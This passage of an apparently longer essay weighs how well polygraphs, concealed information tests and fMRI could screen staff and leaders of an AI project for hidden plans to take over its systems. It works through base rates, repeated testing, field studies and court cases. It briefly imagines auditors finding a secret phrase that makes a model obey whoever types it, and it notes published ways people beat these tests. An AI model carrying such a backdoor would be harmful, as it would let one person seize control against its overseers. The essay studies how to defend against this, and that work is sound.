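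To see what a pass is worth, suppose that independent review of every change to a model costs the project 1 unit, that a successful takeover would do 1,000 units of harm, and that review would prevent half of all takeovers. For simplicity, suppose also that every hidden plan would otherwise succeed. If the risk is 20%, review prevents an average of 100 units of harm. If the leader passes and the risk falls to 6%, it prevents about 28 units, which is still far more than it costs. The board should keep the review whether the leader passes or not. (All these numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever the harm is very large compared with the cost of the safeguard.)

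A pass is much more useful for choosing between people. If a board has several equally good candidates, each with a 20% chance of having a hidden plan, it can cut the risk by more than two-thirds by appointing the first one who passes, after testing an average of only 1.4 candidates. Around 44% of the candidates it rejected would be honest, but rejecting an applicant usually harms an organisation less than losing an established employee.

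That argument helps less with a founder who already runs the company, since the board has no similar candidate to replace them. A 56% chance of a hidden plan is too high to ignore, but most people would consider it far too low to justify dismissing someone as a traitor. The board could respond by making sure the founder can't control the systems alone, which it might have done even without a test.

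A stricter threshold could reduce the 6% risk that remains after a pass. The National Research Council says stricter thresholds make more sense when missing a guilty person would do more damage. With an accuracy index of 0.90, a threshold that caught 95% of leaders with a hidden plan would reduce the risk after a pass to about 2%. But it would also flag about 43% of honest leaders, and a fail would raise the probability of a plan to only 35%.

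The harm done by each undetected spy is also very difficult to value. The National Research Council called this the hardest estimate to make, because some spies do almost no damage and others do an enormous amount. Many of the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were junior people who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets. Of the spies caught since 1978, 38% were on their first attempt. An AI project has no comparable record of attempted takeovers. The council advised against trusting a single cost-benefit calculation, partly because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh morale at the laboratories against a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

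### Testing people more than once

Repeating an unreliable test is an obvious remedy. If the errors in two tests were independent, failing both would multiply the odds of guilt by 25. In the project with 1,000 staff, about 26 honest people and 1.3 disloyal ones would fail twice, so the positive predictive value would rise from 1% to about 5%. The chance that a leader who passed twice had a hidden plan would be only 1.4%.

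But the errors in repeated tests of the same person aren't independent. The scrupulous engineer fails because the accusation troubles her more than her few old misdeeds do, and that will probably still be true next week. A spy who stays calm in the first test has a good chance of staying calm in the second, having already had some practice.

Suppose that 10% of honest people always fail for lasting reasons like these, while the other 90% fail about 7% of the time by chance. The overall false positive rate is still 16%, but after two rounds about 104 honest staff have failed both tests, instead of 26. A third round would clear only about four of them, because nearly all the rest always fail.

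Repeated passes are also weaker evidence if some liars are consistently better at passing than others. If one in ten people with a hidden plan can always pass, and the false positives follow the pattern above, a leader who passes twice has about a 3.4% chance of having a plan. That is better than 6%, but more than double what it would be if errors were independent.

The project must also decide what to do with people who pass one test and fail the other. Assuming the tests' errors are independent, flagging only those who fail both catches 64% of disloyal people instead of 80%. Flagging anyone who fails either test catches 96%, but also wrongly flags 29% of honest people.

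The National Research Council thought that if Robert Hanssen had taken the FBI's polygraph test three times during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage, even without countermeasures. If each test had a lenient threshold that caught 20% of spies, and the errors were independent, he would have had a 51% chance of passing all three. If he had failed one, many innocent colleagues would have failed too.

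### Using a flag to start an investigation

Careful advocates of polygraph screening think a failed test should lead only to an investigation. If the test and the investigation make independent errors, the sensitivity of the whole process is the product of their sensitivities, and its false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates.

Suppose that an investigation of someone's finances, contacts and computer use exposes 70% of disloyal people and wrongly implicates 1% of honest ones. These figures are invented, and the second is probably generous. In the project with 1,000 staff, there are three ways to use it:

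| Who is investigated | Investigations | Disloyal people exposed | Honest people wrongly implicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Those who fail the polygraph | 161 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| The same number, picked at random | 161 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Investigating someone who failed the polygraph is about five times as likely to expose a disloyal person as investigating someone chosen at random. Around 41% of the people implicated by these investigations are disloyal, compared with 1% of those who fail the polygraph. The base-rate objection doesn't rule out this scheme. The project investigates about 100 honest people for every disloyal person it flags, and whether that is too many depends on how much damage the disloyal person could do. It could be worthwhile for a project that might build the most dangerous technology in the world.

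However, the scheme needs a second stage that works. At the Energy Department, the investigation that followed a flag almost always cleared the person, unless they had already made an admission. One would expect this if nearly everyone flagged was innocent, but also if investigators couldn't recognise a careful spy.

The two stages may also wrongly flag the same people. An honest engineer with family abroad may feel nervous when the examiner asks about foreign contacts, and the same family may look suspicious to an investigator. An investigator who knows that someone failed the test may also read more into an unusual bank transfer. Multiplying the two false positive rates then gives too low a figure, and more than 1.6 honest people are implicated.

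Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give a failed test relative to the other evidence. The National Research Council repeatedly asked the Energy Department for the manual that was supposed to explain this. Officials first said that the manual was for official use only, then that they were still writing it. As far as the council could tell, no other agency had a written standard either.

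An agency that wants to catch most spies has to set a strict threshold and pay for many investigations. To save money, it may be tempted to set a lenient threshold instead, which lets most spies pass. The low failure rates at the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the FBI suggested to the council that all three had set lenient thresholds. People who pass usually face no further investigation, so under a lenient threshold most spies need to pass only the first and cheapest test.

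A project could instead test people only after other evidence has drawn attention to them. Suppose that access logs show 20 of the 1,000 staff downloading files they had no clear reason to need, and that one of the 20 is disloyal. The base rate in this group is 5%. The polygraph would flag about three of the honest people and have an 80% chance of catching the disloyal one. About one flag in five would be correct, instead of one in 100.

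The council thought an earlier screen of this kind would greatly reduce the problem of false positives, but it found no research on whether the polygraph works better early or late in a series of tests. In this example, the second disloyal person left nothing unusual in the logs, so they would never take the test.

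## Tests for concealed knowledge

The concealed information test checks whether a suspect recognises a secret detail of an event, not whether they are lying. The psychologist David Lykken made it known in two papers in 1959 and 1960. Some researchers still call it the guilty knowledge test.

*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) gives the example of a theft from a shop. The police know that the thief took a ring, but haven't told anyone. The examiner names a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch and a ring, 20 to 30 seconds apart, while sensors record the suspect's reactions. Someone who knows nothing about the theft has no reason to react differently to the ring. The thief recognises it, which typically raises skin conductance, slows the heart and dampens breathing. The examiner repeats the list several times in different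 orders, then asks about another detail, such as the time of the theft.

Most researchers explain these changes as an *orienting response*, the body's automatic reaction to something new or significant. The suspect doesn't have to lie to produce one. In some versions of the test, suspects only listen to the items or repeat them aloud.

### The risk to innocent people

An innocent person who can't tell which of five items is the right one has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to it. The chance of this happening on all *n* independent questions is (1/5)ⁿ, which is 4% for two questions, 0.8% for three and about 0.03% for five.

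Insisting on a perfect score would let most guilty people through, however. Suppose that people who know the details react most strongly to the right item 70% of the time. (This figure is invented.) The examiner could then choose between rules like these:

| Strongest reaction to the right item | Innocent people flagged | People with the knowledge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| On the only question | 20% | 70% |
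| On both of 2 questions | 4% | 49% |
| On at least 3 of 4 | 2.7% | 65% |
| On at least 4 of 6 | 1.7% | 74% |
| On all 6 | 0.006% | 12% |

With six questions, the examiner can catch slightly more guilty people than with one, while flagging less than a tenth as many innocent people.

The calculation's reliability depends on how well the items are chosen. If most people would guess that a thief took the ring, innocent suspects may react to the ring too. An examiner can check for this by asking uninvolved people to guess the answers.

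### Why critics of the polygraph accept this test

Gershon Ben-Shakhar has spent much of his career attacking the comparison question test, but he is one of the main supporters of the concealed information test. In *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012), he calls it the only physiological method with a proper scientific basis.

Unlike in the comparison question test, innocent people can't tell which item is about the crime, so a frightened but innocent engineer should react about equally to all five items. Two experiments that varied how much stress people felt during the test found no effect on the results.

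The examiner also doesn't need to lead anyone into denying past misdeeds. A computer can present the items, and an examiner who doesn't know the right answer can't reveal it through tone of voice. Above all, the examiner can calculate the false positive rate in advance.

The orienting response doesn't fully explain these results. It should slow the heart for only a few seconds, but in these tests the slowing can last for 15 seconds. Part of the reaction may come from the effort of hiding recognition. This uncertainty is about why guilty people react, and it doesn't weaken the protection for innocent people.

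### Laboratory results

In Lykken's first experiment, which measured only skin conductance, the test caught 88% of people who had committed a mock crime and flagged no innocent people. Later results were less consistent. *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, 2003) combined 80 laboratory studies of skin conductance, covering 5,198 participants in total. The average *effect size* was 1.55, meaning that the average scores of people with and without the knowledge were 1.55 standard deviations apart. This corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.86 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. For mock crimes, the average effect size was 2.09, or an index of about 0.93.

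A later meta-analysis, which Matsuda and colleagues cite, found an accuracy index of 0.85 for skin conductance, 0.77 for breathing and 0.74 for heart rate. The National Research Council's median for laboratory studies of the comparison question test was also 0.85. So skin conductance alone does about as well in this test as a full set of sensors in the comparison question test, and combining it with other signals does better. But the laboratory evidence doesn't show that the critics' preferred test is much more accurate overall. Most of its errors in the laboratory are missed guilty people. One pooled estimate put the false positive rate at 4.1% and the share of guilty people missed at 19.4%.

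Another version uses electrodes on the scalp to record the *P300*, a rise in voltage about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful. In *Decoding deception with the P300*, Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025) combined 54 experiments and found an average effect size of 1.59, almost the same as the 2003 figure for skin conductance. Most P300 studies include no innocent participants and only compare each person's responses to the right and wrong items, so they provide little evidence about false positives. Ben-Shakhar also noted in 2012 that 80% of the P300 studies in one meta-analysis came from J. Peter Rosenfeld's laboratory.

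A suspect can try to beat any of these versions by making the wrong items meaningful, for example by biting the tongue or recalling an exciting memory whenever a wrong item appears. Such countermeasures weakened the skin conductance results in two experiments but did not change the breathing results. Rosenfeld's group designed a P300 procedure that adds a second task to each trial. Knappe and colleagues describe this procedure as resistant to countermeasures, though not immune.

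The cheapest version of the test needs only a laptop. The suspect presses "yes" for a few words memorised beforehand and "no" for everything else, as fast as possible. Suspects who know about the crime tend to press "no" more slowly for words connected with it. In *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample*, Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer (2019) tried this on 27 inmates of a German youth detention centre who had imagined stealing a ring and a phone from a handbag. The inmates took an average of 1,033 milliseconds to reject words connected with the imagined theft and 744 to reject other words. A comparison group of 25 young men showed a similar delay. But everyone in the experiment knew the details of the theft, so it couldn't measure how often the test flags people who don't.

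### Eye-tracking against the polygraph

Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, gave the same people two versions of the test. Twenty volunteers put on a cap and gloves, let themselves into a lecturer's office, copied exam questions from a laptop and hid the copy in a black bag. Another 19 waited and learned nothing about the theft. In the eye-tracking test, a screen showed one item from the theft beside three others, and a program classified people by their pupils and where they looked. The program classified 37 of the 39 people correctly, and the other two were thieves it missed.

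A polygraph examiner scored the same people's skin conductance charts. Five charts were unusable, and some volunteers appeared to have breathed deeply or moved their fingers to distort the results. The examiner classified 30 of the other 34 people correctly, but wrongly flagged two innocent people and missed two thieves.

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the eye-tracking test had seven questions while the polygraph had four. The researchers tried three types of program with many settings. The other two types correctly classified only 64% and 74% of people, and picking the best program using the same 39 volunteers makes it look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

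The polygraph's false positives were predictable. The examiner gave 2 points when the right item produced the strongest of five reactions and 1 point when it produced the second strongest. Anyone who scored at least 5 points out of 8 was flagged. An innocent person who reacts at random has about a 10% chance (63 in 625) of reaching 5 points, so about two of the 17 innocent people would be likely to fail. Requiring 6 points would have reduced the chance to under 4%.

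Celniak and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to control their eyes than their breathing, but the researchers didn't tell any participants how to cheat. Another 2026 study, *Looking to Deceive*, found that eye-movement tests are worse at distinguishing people who have the knowledge from those who don't when people deliberately control their gaze.

### Japan, and the gap between laboratory and field

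Japan is the only country where police use the concealed information test widely. About 100 examiners handle some 5,000 cases a year, and they don't use the comparison question test. An examination usually includes four to seven questions. The examiner first shows the suspect every item and drops any question if the suspect admits to knowing the right answer. The examiner also often replaces other items that matter personally to the suspect, such as a watch the suspect has just bought. Japan's Supreme Court accepted polygraph results as evidence in 1968, but they are used in only a few court cases a year.

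Japanese examiners do well on laboratory data. When 36 of them scored charts from 152 volunteers without knowing who had committed a mock theft, they reached no conclusion in 20% of cases. In the rest, they correctly identified 86% of the thieves and cleared 95% of the innocent volunteers.

Concealed knowledge is harder to detect in real cases. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes an analysis of 113 questions put to 38 suspects. Later investigation confirmed that all of them had known the answers, but skin conductance revealed the knowledge on only 52.5% of the questions. A whole examination should do better, because it combines several signals and questions. The analysis included no innocent suspects, so it couldn't estimate the false positive rate.

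Two studies of Israeli police cases did include innocent suspects. The false positive rates were 2% and 5%, as low as in the laboratory, but the tests missed 42% and 20% of guilty people. The examiners had asked each suspect only two or so questions, right after a comparison question test, which may have dulled the suspects' reactions. In 2012, Ben-Shakhar knew of no other published field studies of accuracy.

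One reason for the gap is that volunteers usually learn the details well and take the test almost immediately. When researchers waited a week or two, people had forgotten minor details, such as a picture on the wall, though they still reacted to central ones, such as the weapon. Roughly one person in four also shows little skin conductance response to anything.

Investigators must also find enough secret details. According to a 1993 estimate, the FBI could have used the test in only about 13% of the cases in which it used polygraphs. Ben-Shakhar thinks habit better explains why the test is rare in the West, since the Japanese police find suitable details thousands of times a year. When he wrote, only five of the 20 certified American polygraph schools formally taught the test.

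### A leaked file

Suppose someone at an AI project has copied a confidential file about an unreleased model, given the copy a harmless name and sent it to an outside storage service. Fifty people could have done it. The investigators have found the new name and the storage service and told no one. The original file's name would be useless in a test, because everyone who worked on the file would recognise the name.

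The examiner presents five plausible file names and five storage services, and flags anyone who reacts most strongly to the right answer both times. With the rates in the table above, the test has a 49% chance of flagging the culprit and flags an average of two of the 49 innocent people. Someone who is flagged is about 20% likely to be the culprit, compared with 9% for the strict polygraph test in the earlier example of one leaker among 50 suspects. If the investigators find two more details and flag anyone who reacts most strongly to the right answer for at least three of the four, the likelihood rises to 33%, or to 86% if only five people had access.

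A pass means much less, because the culprit has about a one-in-three chance of passing even with four questions. The culprit may have forgotten the file name, or may never have seen it if a script did the copying.

A positive result means that the person tested probably knows the details, but investigators still have to find out how they learned them. The person may have helped the culprit, heard about the leak from a friend or seen a colleague's screen. Japanese examiners report on each question separately for this reason. An employee who recognises the storage service but not the file name might have lent someone an account without knowing what it would be used for.

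Now suppose the security team emails a few managers to ask whether they have seen the file, and the email includes its new name. Somebody also mentions the storage service over lunch, and soon ten innocent suspects know both details. If they react as strongly as the culprit, the test flags six or seven innocent people on average, and someone who fails is only about 7% likely to be the culprit. Once all 50 suspects know both details, failing the test gives no evidence about who did it.

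Researchers have tried to separate culprits from innocent people who have heard the details. One approach is to ask "Did you send it to …?" instead of "Was it sent to …?", so that only the culprit is lying. In one experiment this reduced false positives among informed innocent people, but only to 50%, and a later experiment found no benefit. Delaying the test can help, because innocent people tend to forget such details sooner than culprits do. The Japanese practice of showing the items first lets an honest employee say, "I saw that name in an email," but the culprit can say the same once the name has circulated.

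A project that wants to keep this option open therefore has to decide, on the day it discovers a leak, which details to keep secret. Keeping them secret may conflict with the need to warn staff, and a newspaper could reveal them anyway by publishing the file.

Investigators can also use a *searching* version of the test when they don't know the answer. Japanese examiners use it to look for missing people and weapons, and an AI project might use it with a list of journalists who could have received a file. Its results are harder to interpret. Matsuda and colleagues applied a threshold strict enough to avoid false positives to the data from the 152 volunteers. This left 55% of results inconclusive, and among the rest, the test identified only 64% of the thieves.

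### Plans that nobody has carried out

The secret details that the test needs can come from a plan as well as a past act. In *A mock terrorism application of the P300-based concealed information test*, Meixner and Rosenfeld (2011) asked 12 students to plan a bombing in Houston in July, while 12 others planned a holiday. The students then saw lists of six cities, six months and six types of attack. The test flagged all 12 students who had planned the bombing and none of those who had planned a holiday.

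The researchers also analysed the results as if they didn't know the right answers. They still identified ten of the 12 planners, with no false positives, and 21 of the 36 details of the plot. But they chose their thresholds after seeing the results, which an investigator with a real suspect couldn't do. They had also put the right answers, Houston, July and a bomb, on the lists. Rosenfeld told Time that the test had "limited application", because against terrorism "you'd need to have some chatter and intel" to know what to look for.

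Other experiments reduced how much the examiner had to know. Meijer, Bente and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, had 20 groups of five students choose a country, a city and a street for an attack. The examiner measured all five members' skin conductance together, then asked about cities in the country they reacted to most. This method identified the correct street for seven groups and a wrong one for four, and was inconclusive for nine. The examiner still had the lists the students had chosen from.

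Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, tested for concealed knowledge without a list of possible answers. They told about half of 81 people where a bomb would be, then showed all of them a dot moving along a road on a map. They had picked an unlikely spot for the bomb after asking 30 other students to guess the location. The accuracy index was only about 0.7. Investigators who searched the quarter of the road around the point where an informed person reacted most would have had about a 45% chance of finding the bomb, compared with 25% by luck. They would also have needed to know which road to show.

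In all these studies, the examiner knew there was a plot and roughly what kind. A project that screens its staff for disloyalty doesn't know whether there is a plot, let alone what kind. It could read out a list of foreign states and look for a reaction, but an honest engineer would probably react to the country where her parents live, so the test would mostly detect where people are from. Meixner and Rosenfeld had to exclude three students because Houston or July already meant something to them.

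A project might instead look for knowledge that only a foreign intelligence officer would have. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reports 76 tests without an error, some of them for knowledge unique to FBI agents. Farwell developed this method commercially, so independent results would be more convincing. Even a perfect test of this kind would miss an engineer whom another state had bribed or blackmailed, because the engineer would not have an officer's training.

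The test is even less suited to a chief executive who privately intends to seize control of an AI system. Her plan may not yet include a place, date or name that an examiner could hide among alternatives. Some methods search for unknown details by pooling the reactions of people who share a secret. They need at least two such people, and preferably five or more, so they can't help if she has told nobody.

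If she acted on the plan, she might create the details the test needs. Suppose auditors found a secret phrase that made the company's model obey whoever typed it. They could keep the phrase to themselves and test which of the few people able to alter the model recognised it.

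## Whether brain scans and automated analysis detect lies better

Fear can change all the signals a polygraph records. In the early 2000s, researchers began using MRI brain scanners to look for signs of lying that an honest but frightened person wouldn't show. Others have since trained software to pick out liars from their eyes, voices, faces or written words.

### How an fMRI lie study works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, as Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues (2016) explain in *fMRI and Lie Detection*. The volunteer keeps still inside a large magnet, reads questions on a screen and answers by pressing buttons.

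A scan of somebody lying reveals little by itself, because the person is also reading, remembering and moving a finger. Researchers therefore average the scans from many lies and subtract the average of the scans from many truthful answers, which should cancel out anything common to both. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) describes the usual theory that the remaining brain activity occurs because the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it.

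The subtraction works only if the lies and the truthful answers are alike in every other way. In one early set of scans, volunteers pressed one button for lies and another, much less often, for truthful answers, so some of the difference between the scans could have come from choosing the less-used button.

Wagner and colleagues describe a 2014 analysis that pooled 23 experiments. Several regions, mostly towards the front of the brain, were more active during lies in many of the experiments, though none was active in all of them. People also use these regions to plan, concentrate, hold things in mind and resist impulses, so an honest engineer trying hard to remember which files she opened last March could activate them too.

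A reliable difference between the average brain activity of liars and truthful people can still be nearly useless for judging one person. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers scan 100 liars and 100 truthful people and find that activity in one brain region is half a standard deviation higher in the liars. A difference that large would turn up by chance less than once in 2,000 experiments, so the researchers could be very confident that it was real. But if they used the midpoint between the two averages to decide who was lying, they would classify only about 60% of people correctly.

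To do better, researchers use a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples, to combine data from many brain regions. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes and records a number for each. The classifier gives each cube a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and labels the answer a lie if the total is high enough. With thousands of weights to adjust, it can fit almost any small group perfectly, so researchers have to test it on people whose scans it hasn't learned from.

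### Early results for individuals

The first attempts to judge single answers used the scans with the unusual button. One statistical method correctly labelled 78% of the answers as true or false and a more flexible one 88%, but nobody knows how much of that accuracy was due to the button.

The neuroscientist Andrew Kozel and his colleagues staged thefts in which volunteers took a ring or a watch from a drawer, hid it in a locker and then denied having taken anything. In three experiments of this type, the scans showed which object a person had taken between 71% and 90% of the time, according to Wagner and colleagues.

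Everyone in these experiments had taken something, so they didn't test whether scans can show if somebody is a thief. Kozel's group tried that harder task in 2009. They began with 36 volunteers and kept the 25 whose ring or watch the scans had correctly identified. Some of them then committed a second staged crime and some didn't, but all of them denied it. The method flagged all nine of the guilty people it tested, but also ten of the 15 innocent ones.

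If the project with 1,000 staff and two spies used a test with these error rates, it would catch both spies but also flag about 665 loyal employees, compared with 160 for the strict polygraph test in the same example. Nine guilty people are also too few to show that the method catches everyone. A test that catches only 72% of guilty people would still catch all nine in about one in 20 experiments.

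The scans in these experiments may not have shown deception. Somebody who picks up a ring, carries it down a corridor and hides it will remember it better than a watch left in a drawer. In 2008, Jonathan Hakun and colleagues asked people to choose a number secretly, then showed them a series of numbers in the scanner. The chosen number produced more activity in the regions supposedly involved in lying, even when people looked at it silently. The extra activity is therefore a sign of recognition, which a concealed information test can already look for with much cheaper equipment.

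### Brain scans against the polygraph

The fairest direct comparison of polygraphs and fMRI so far is by Langleben (2016) and his co-workers at the University of Pennsylvania. Each of 28 volunteers secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8. They then had a polygraph test and an fMRI scan two hours apart, and half had the polygraph first. In both tests, they denied having written any of the numbers. Polygraph examiners give a very similar number demonstration before a real test.

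Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years' experience, read the charts, while three brain-imaging specialists who had never worked on deception read the scans after 15 minutes of training. All six worked independently, without knowing the numbers. A guess had a one-in-six chance of being right. A majority of the imaging specialists picked the correct number for 24 of the 28 people (86%), and a majority of the polygraph examiners did so for 20 (71%).

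Langleben reports that this difference is highly significant. However, the calculation treats each expert's verdict as separate evidence, even though three experts looking at the same scan mostly agree. When each person tested is counted once, only the scans were right for seven people and only the polygraph was right for three. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

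The two groups of experts agreed on a number for 17 people and were right every time. Langleben suggests using the methods together to protect innocent people. Two groups that err independently will rarely choose the same wrong number out of five, however, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Both groups failed with only one volunteer, who had written 5; the imaging specialists chose 8 and most of the polygraph examiners chose 3.

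All 28 people were hiding a number, so the experiment can't show how often a brain scan would flag someone with nothing to hide. They also had little reason to worry about being caught, which Langleben acknowledges could have favoured fMRI, since a polygraph records bodily arousal. No Lie MRI, which sold such scans, paid for part of the study, although the funders had no role in conducting or publishing it.

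### Deceit, selfishness or effort

People usually lie to get something, so a classifier trained on lies might be detecting the wish for gain rather than the lie. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* by scanning 33 people while they played two games.

In the first game, the player saw two ways of dividing some money. Option A might give the player $10 and a stranger $7, while option B did the reverse. The stranger had to choose without seeing the amounts, and the player could send one of two messages, "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the opposite. Recommending the option that paid the player more therefore meant lying. The second game used the same amounts, but the messages were "I prefer that you choose option A" and "I prefer that you choose option B". Players could still selfishly recommend the option that paid them more,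 but neither message was a lie. Nobody told the players which message to send. They lied 55% of the time in the first game and made the selfish choice 62% of the time in the second.

The researchers trained a classifier on scans from the first game, using 32 people at a time and testing it on the one left out. Given two scans from that person, one averaged over all their lies and one over all their honest messages, it correctly identified the lies 78.8% of the time. The researchers then tested the same classifier on scans from the second game, in which nobody had lied. It separated selfish messages from generous ones 69.7% of the time, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. It could not tell a lie from a selfish but honest message.

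Even the 78.8% figure overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had already separated each person's lies from their honest messages. An examiner could do that only by already knowing which messages were lies. On single messages, the accuracy index was 0.566, where 0.5 is chance. The typical laboratory polygraph study scored 0.86, although that was for a whole examination.

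Lee and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Call the classifier's list of weights *b*, and let *c* be a list showing how closely the activity in each part of the brain follows selfish choices in the second game. The dot in *c*·*b* means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If *c*·*b* is above zero, the classifier is picking up selfishness. The correction, in its simplest form, is

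*b*′ = *b* − (*c*·*b* / *c*·*c*) *c*

Then *c*·*b*′ = *c*·*b* − *c*·*b* = 0, so the new weights no longer track selfish choices. The corrected classifier recognised single lies almost as well as before, with an index of 0.560. It could now also distinguish lies from selfish honest messages, but barely, with an index of 0.533. Three other correction methods did no better than chance.

So the scans probably do contain a very faint trace of deceit itself. But the correction removes only signals that the second game also produces, so a classifier could still be responding to guilt, calculation or anything else that is stronger when people lie than when they are openly selfish.

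An AI project would have good reason to worry about a lie detector that responds to selfish motives. A chief executive who is asked about her shares in the company may have selfish thoughts and still answer truthfully. Selfish motives do seem to show up in brain scans. In *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, a classifier distinguished chances to lie for one's own benefit from chances to lie for somebody else's with 98.6% accuracy. Most selfish people have no plan to seize power, so a detector that responded to selfishness would flag many harmless people.

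Effort causes a similar problem. Feng, Hung and Hsieh point out in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain* that lying was harder than telling the truth in most earlier experiments, so the scans may have detected effort. They designed an experiment in which lying and telling the truth were equally difficult. Outside the laboratory, repeating a familiar lie can take less effort than honestly describing something painful or complicated. An early fMRI study found that memorised lies produced less activity than new ones in nearly all the regions associated with lying.

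Practice at lying in general may have the same effect. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* (2018) describes an experiment with 32 young adults in China. The experiment used near-infrared light, which passes through the skull, to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. The method could identify people who seldom lied but not people who lied often, who would be the greater concern for an AI project.

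Brain activity that accompanies lying can also appear when people resist the temptation to lie. In 2009, Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton asked people in a scanner to predict coin flips for money. On some flips, people reported whether they had been right, so they could cheat, and the researchers identified probable cheats by their implausibly high scores. The probable cheats showed extra activity at the front of the brain when they lied, and even more when they passed up a chance to lie and admitted losing. Wagner and colleagues note that nobody knows why, but a detector based on that activity would have flagged some of their honest answers.

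### Lies told on instruction

The coin-flip experiment and the money game are unusual because people chose whether to lie. In most fMRI studies, the researcher tells volunteers when to lie and what about. Wagner and colleagues ask whether following such instructions counts as lying. The volunteer deceives nobody, breaks no promise and loses a few dollars at most if the scan exposes the lie. By contrast, an engineer accused of copying a model's weights could lose her career or go to prison. Few studies have examined how fear, tiredness or anxiety changes the scans, so it is unclear whether high stakes would make real liars easier to catch or make honest people look guilty.

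A scan may also reflect what somebody believes, whether or not the belief is true. In a 2010 experiment, brain activity was much the same whether people correctly recognised a face or wrongly thought they had seen it before. An employee who has forgotten a conversation with a journalist would probably look truthful when denying it.

Volunteers can also cheat brain scans. In a 2011 study by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, people tried to hide which date in a series meant something to them. The scans revealed it every time. The researchers then taught people to make a tiny movement of a finger or toe whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared, and accuracy fell to 33%. In a 2015 experiment, people hid that they remembered a face, or faked remembering one, by changing what they thought about, which a movement sensor in the chair can't detect.

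### Two companies and two criminal trials

Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began selling brain-scan lie detection in 2006. No Lie MRI used a method developed by Langleben's group, and Cephos used one from Kozel's group. According to the Carnegie Council, No Lie MRI claimed 90% accuracy and promised 99% "once product development is complete". The proposal to screen AI researchers with brain scans relies on the 99% figure, which was a forecast for an unfinished product.

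No Lie MRI's chief executive, Joel Huizenga, told IEEE Spectrum in *MRI Lie Detectors* that it made no difference whether people felt guilty, had memorised their story or thought their lie would save the world. The studies of memorised lies and frequent liars suggest that practice does make a difference. Huizenga also expected investors eventually to demand an honesty scan before funding a start-up.

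Cephos's main court test was the case of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies arranged psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing public health insurance for more expensive services than his doctors had provided. He said any mistakes were honest, and Cephos's founder, Steven Laken, offered to scan him for free. Judge Stranch (2012) describes what happened in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*.

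On 30 December 2009, Semrau had two scans of about 16 minutes each. In the first, on the billing codes, Laken's analysis classed him as "not deceptive". In the second, on charges for a particular medical test, it classed him as deceptive. Semrau had said he was tired, so Laken shortened the questions and scanned him again two weeks later. This time he passed, and Laken's report described such a result as "100% accurate".

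Under questioning, Laken admitted that the method had "a huge false positive problem" and flagged truthful people as lying around 60% to 70% of the time. He maintained that a pass could still be trusted, because the test flagged nearly everybody and a liar would therefore hardly ever pass. That holds if the test catches every liar, but the evidence that it does came from small groups of volunteers aged 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63. Laken also conceded that the scan produced a single result for all the answers together, so Semrau could have lied about some of the most important ones.

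The trial judge excluded the scans, and a federal appeals court agreed in September 2012. Federal rules require scientific evidence to come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Nobody knew the scans' error rate outside the laboratory, and none of the published studies had allowed a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two. The court also doubted that the scans would help the jury, which had to decide on dozens of separate acts. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts and acquitted him on most of the others. *Stanford Law School's Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) describes the decision as right, at least given what people knew at the time.

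A month earlier, a Maryland judge had refused to admit a No Lie MRI scan that Gary Smith hoped would clear him of murder. Maryland law required that scientists in the field generally accept the method, and the judge concluded that they did not.

Companies can hire and promote people without following the rules of evidence, but one of the court's objections applies equally to an AI project. The prosecutors hadn't known about Semrau's scans in advance, so his lawyer could have withheld a failed result. A chief executive who wanted to reassure the public could likewise take tests in private and publish only a good result. If a liar has a 20% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, a liar who takes three tests has a 49% chance of passing at least one.

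Cephos later branched out into DNA evidence for lawyers, according to a business listing on MapQuest, which also mentions genetic tests for bowel cancer.

### Turning brain activity into words

While brain-scan lie detection stalled, researchers made rapid progress in working out what words a person is trying to produce.

The best results come from electrodes inside the brain. Surgeons placed 256 of them in the speech area of a man who could barely speak because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. As he tried to talk, a computer turned the signals into text and read it aloud in a voice like his old one. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the system got 99.6% of words right from a vocabulary of 50 on the first day, after 30 minutes of practice. On the second day it got 90.2% right with a vocabulary of 125,000, and with more training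 it reached 97.5%. The system read his attempts to move his mouth, so he had to cooperate to train it and to use it.

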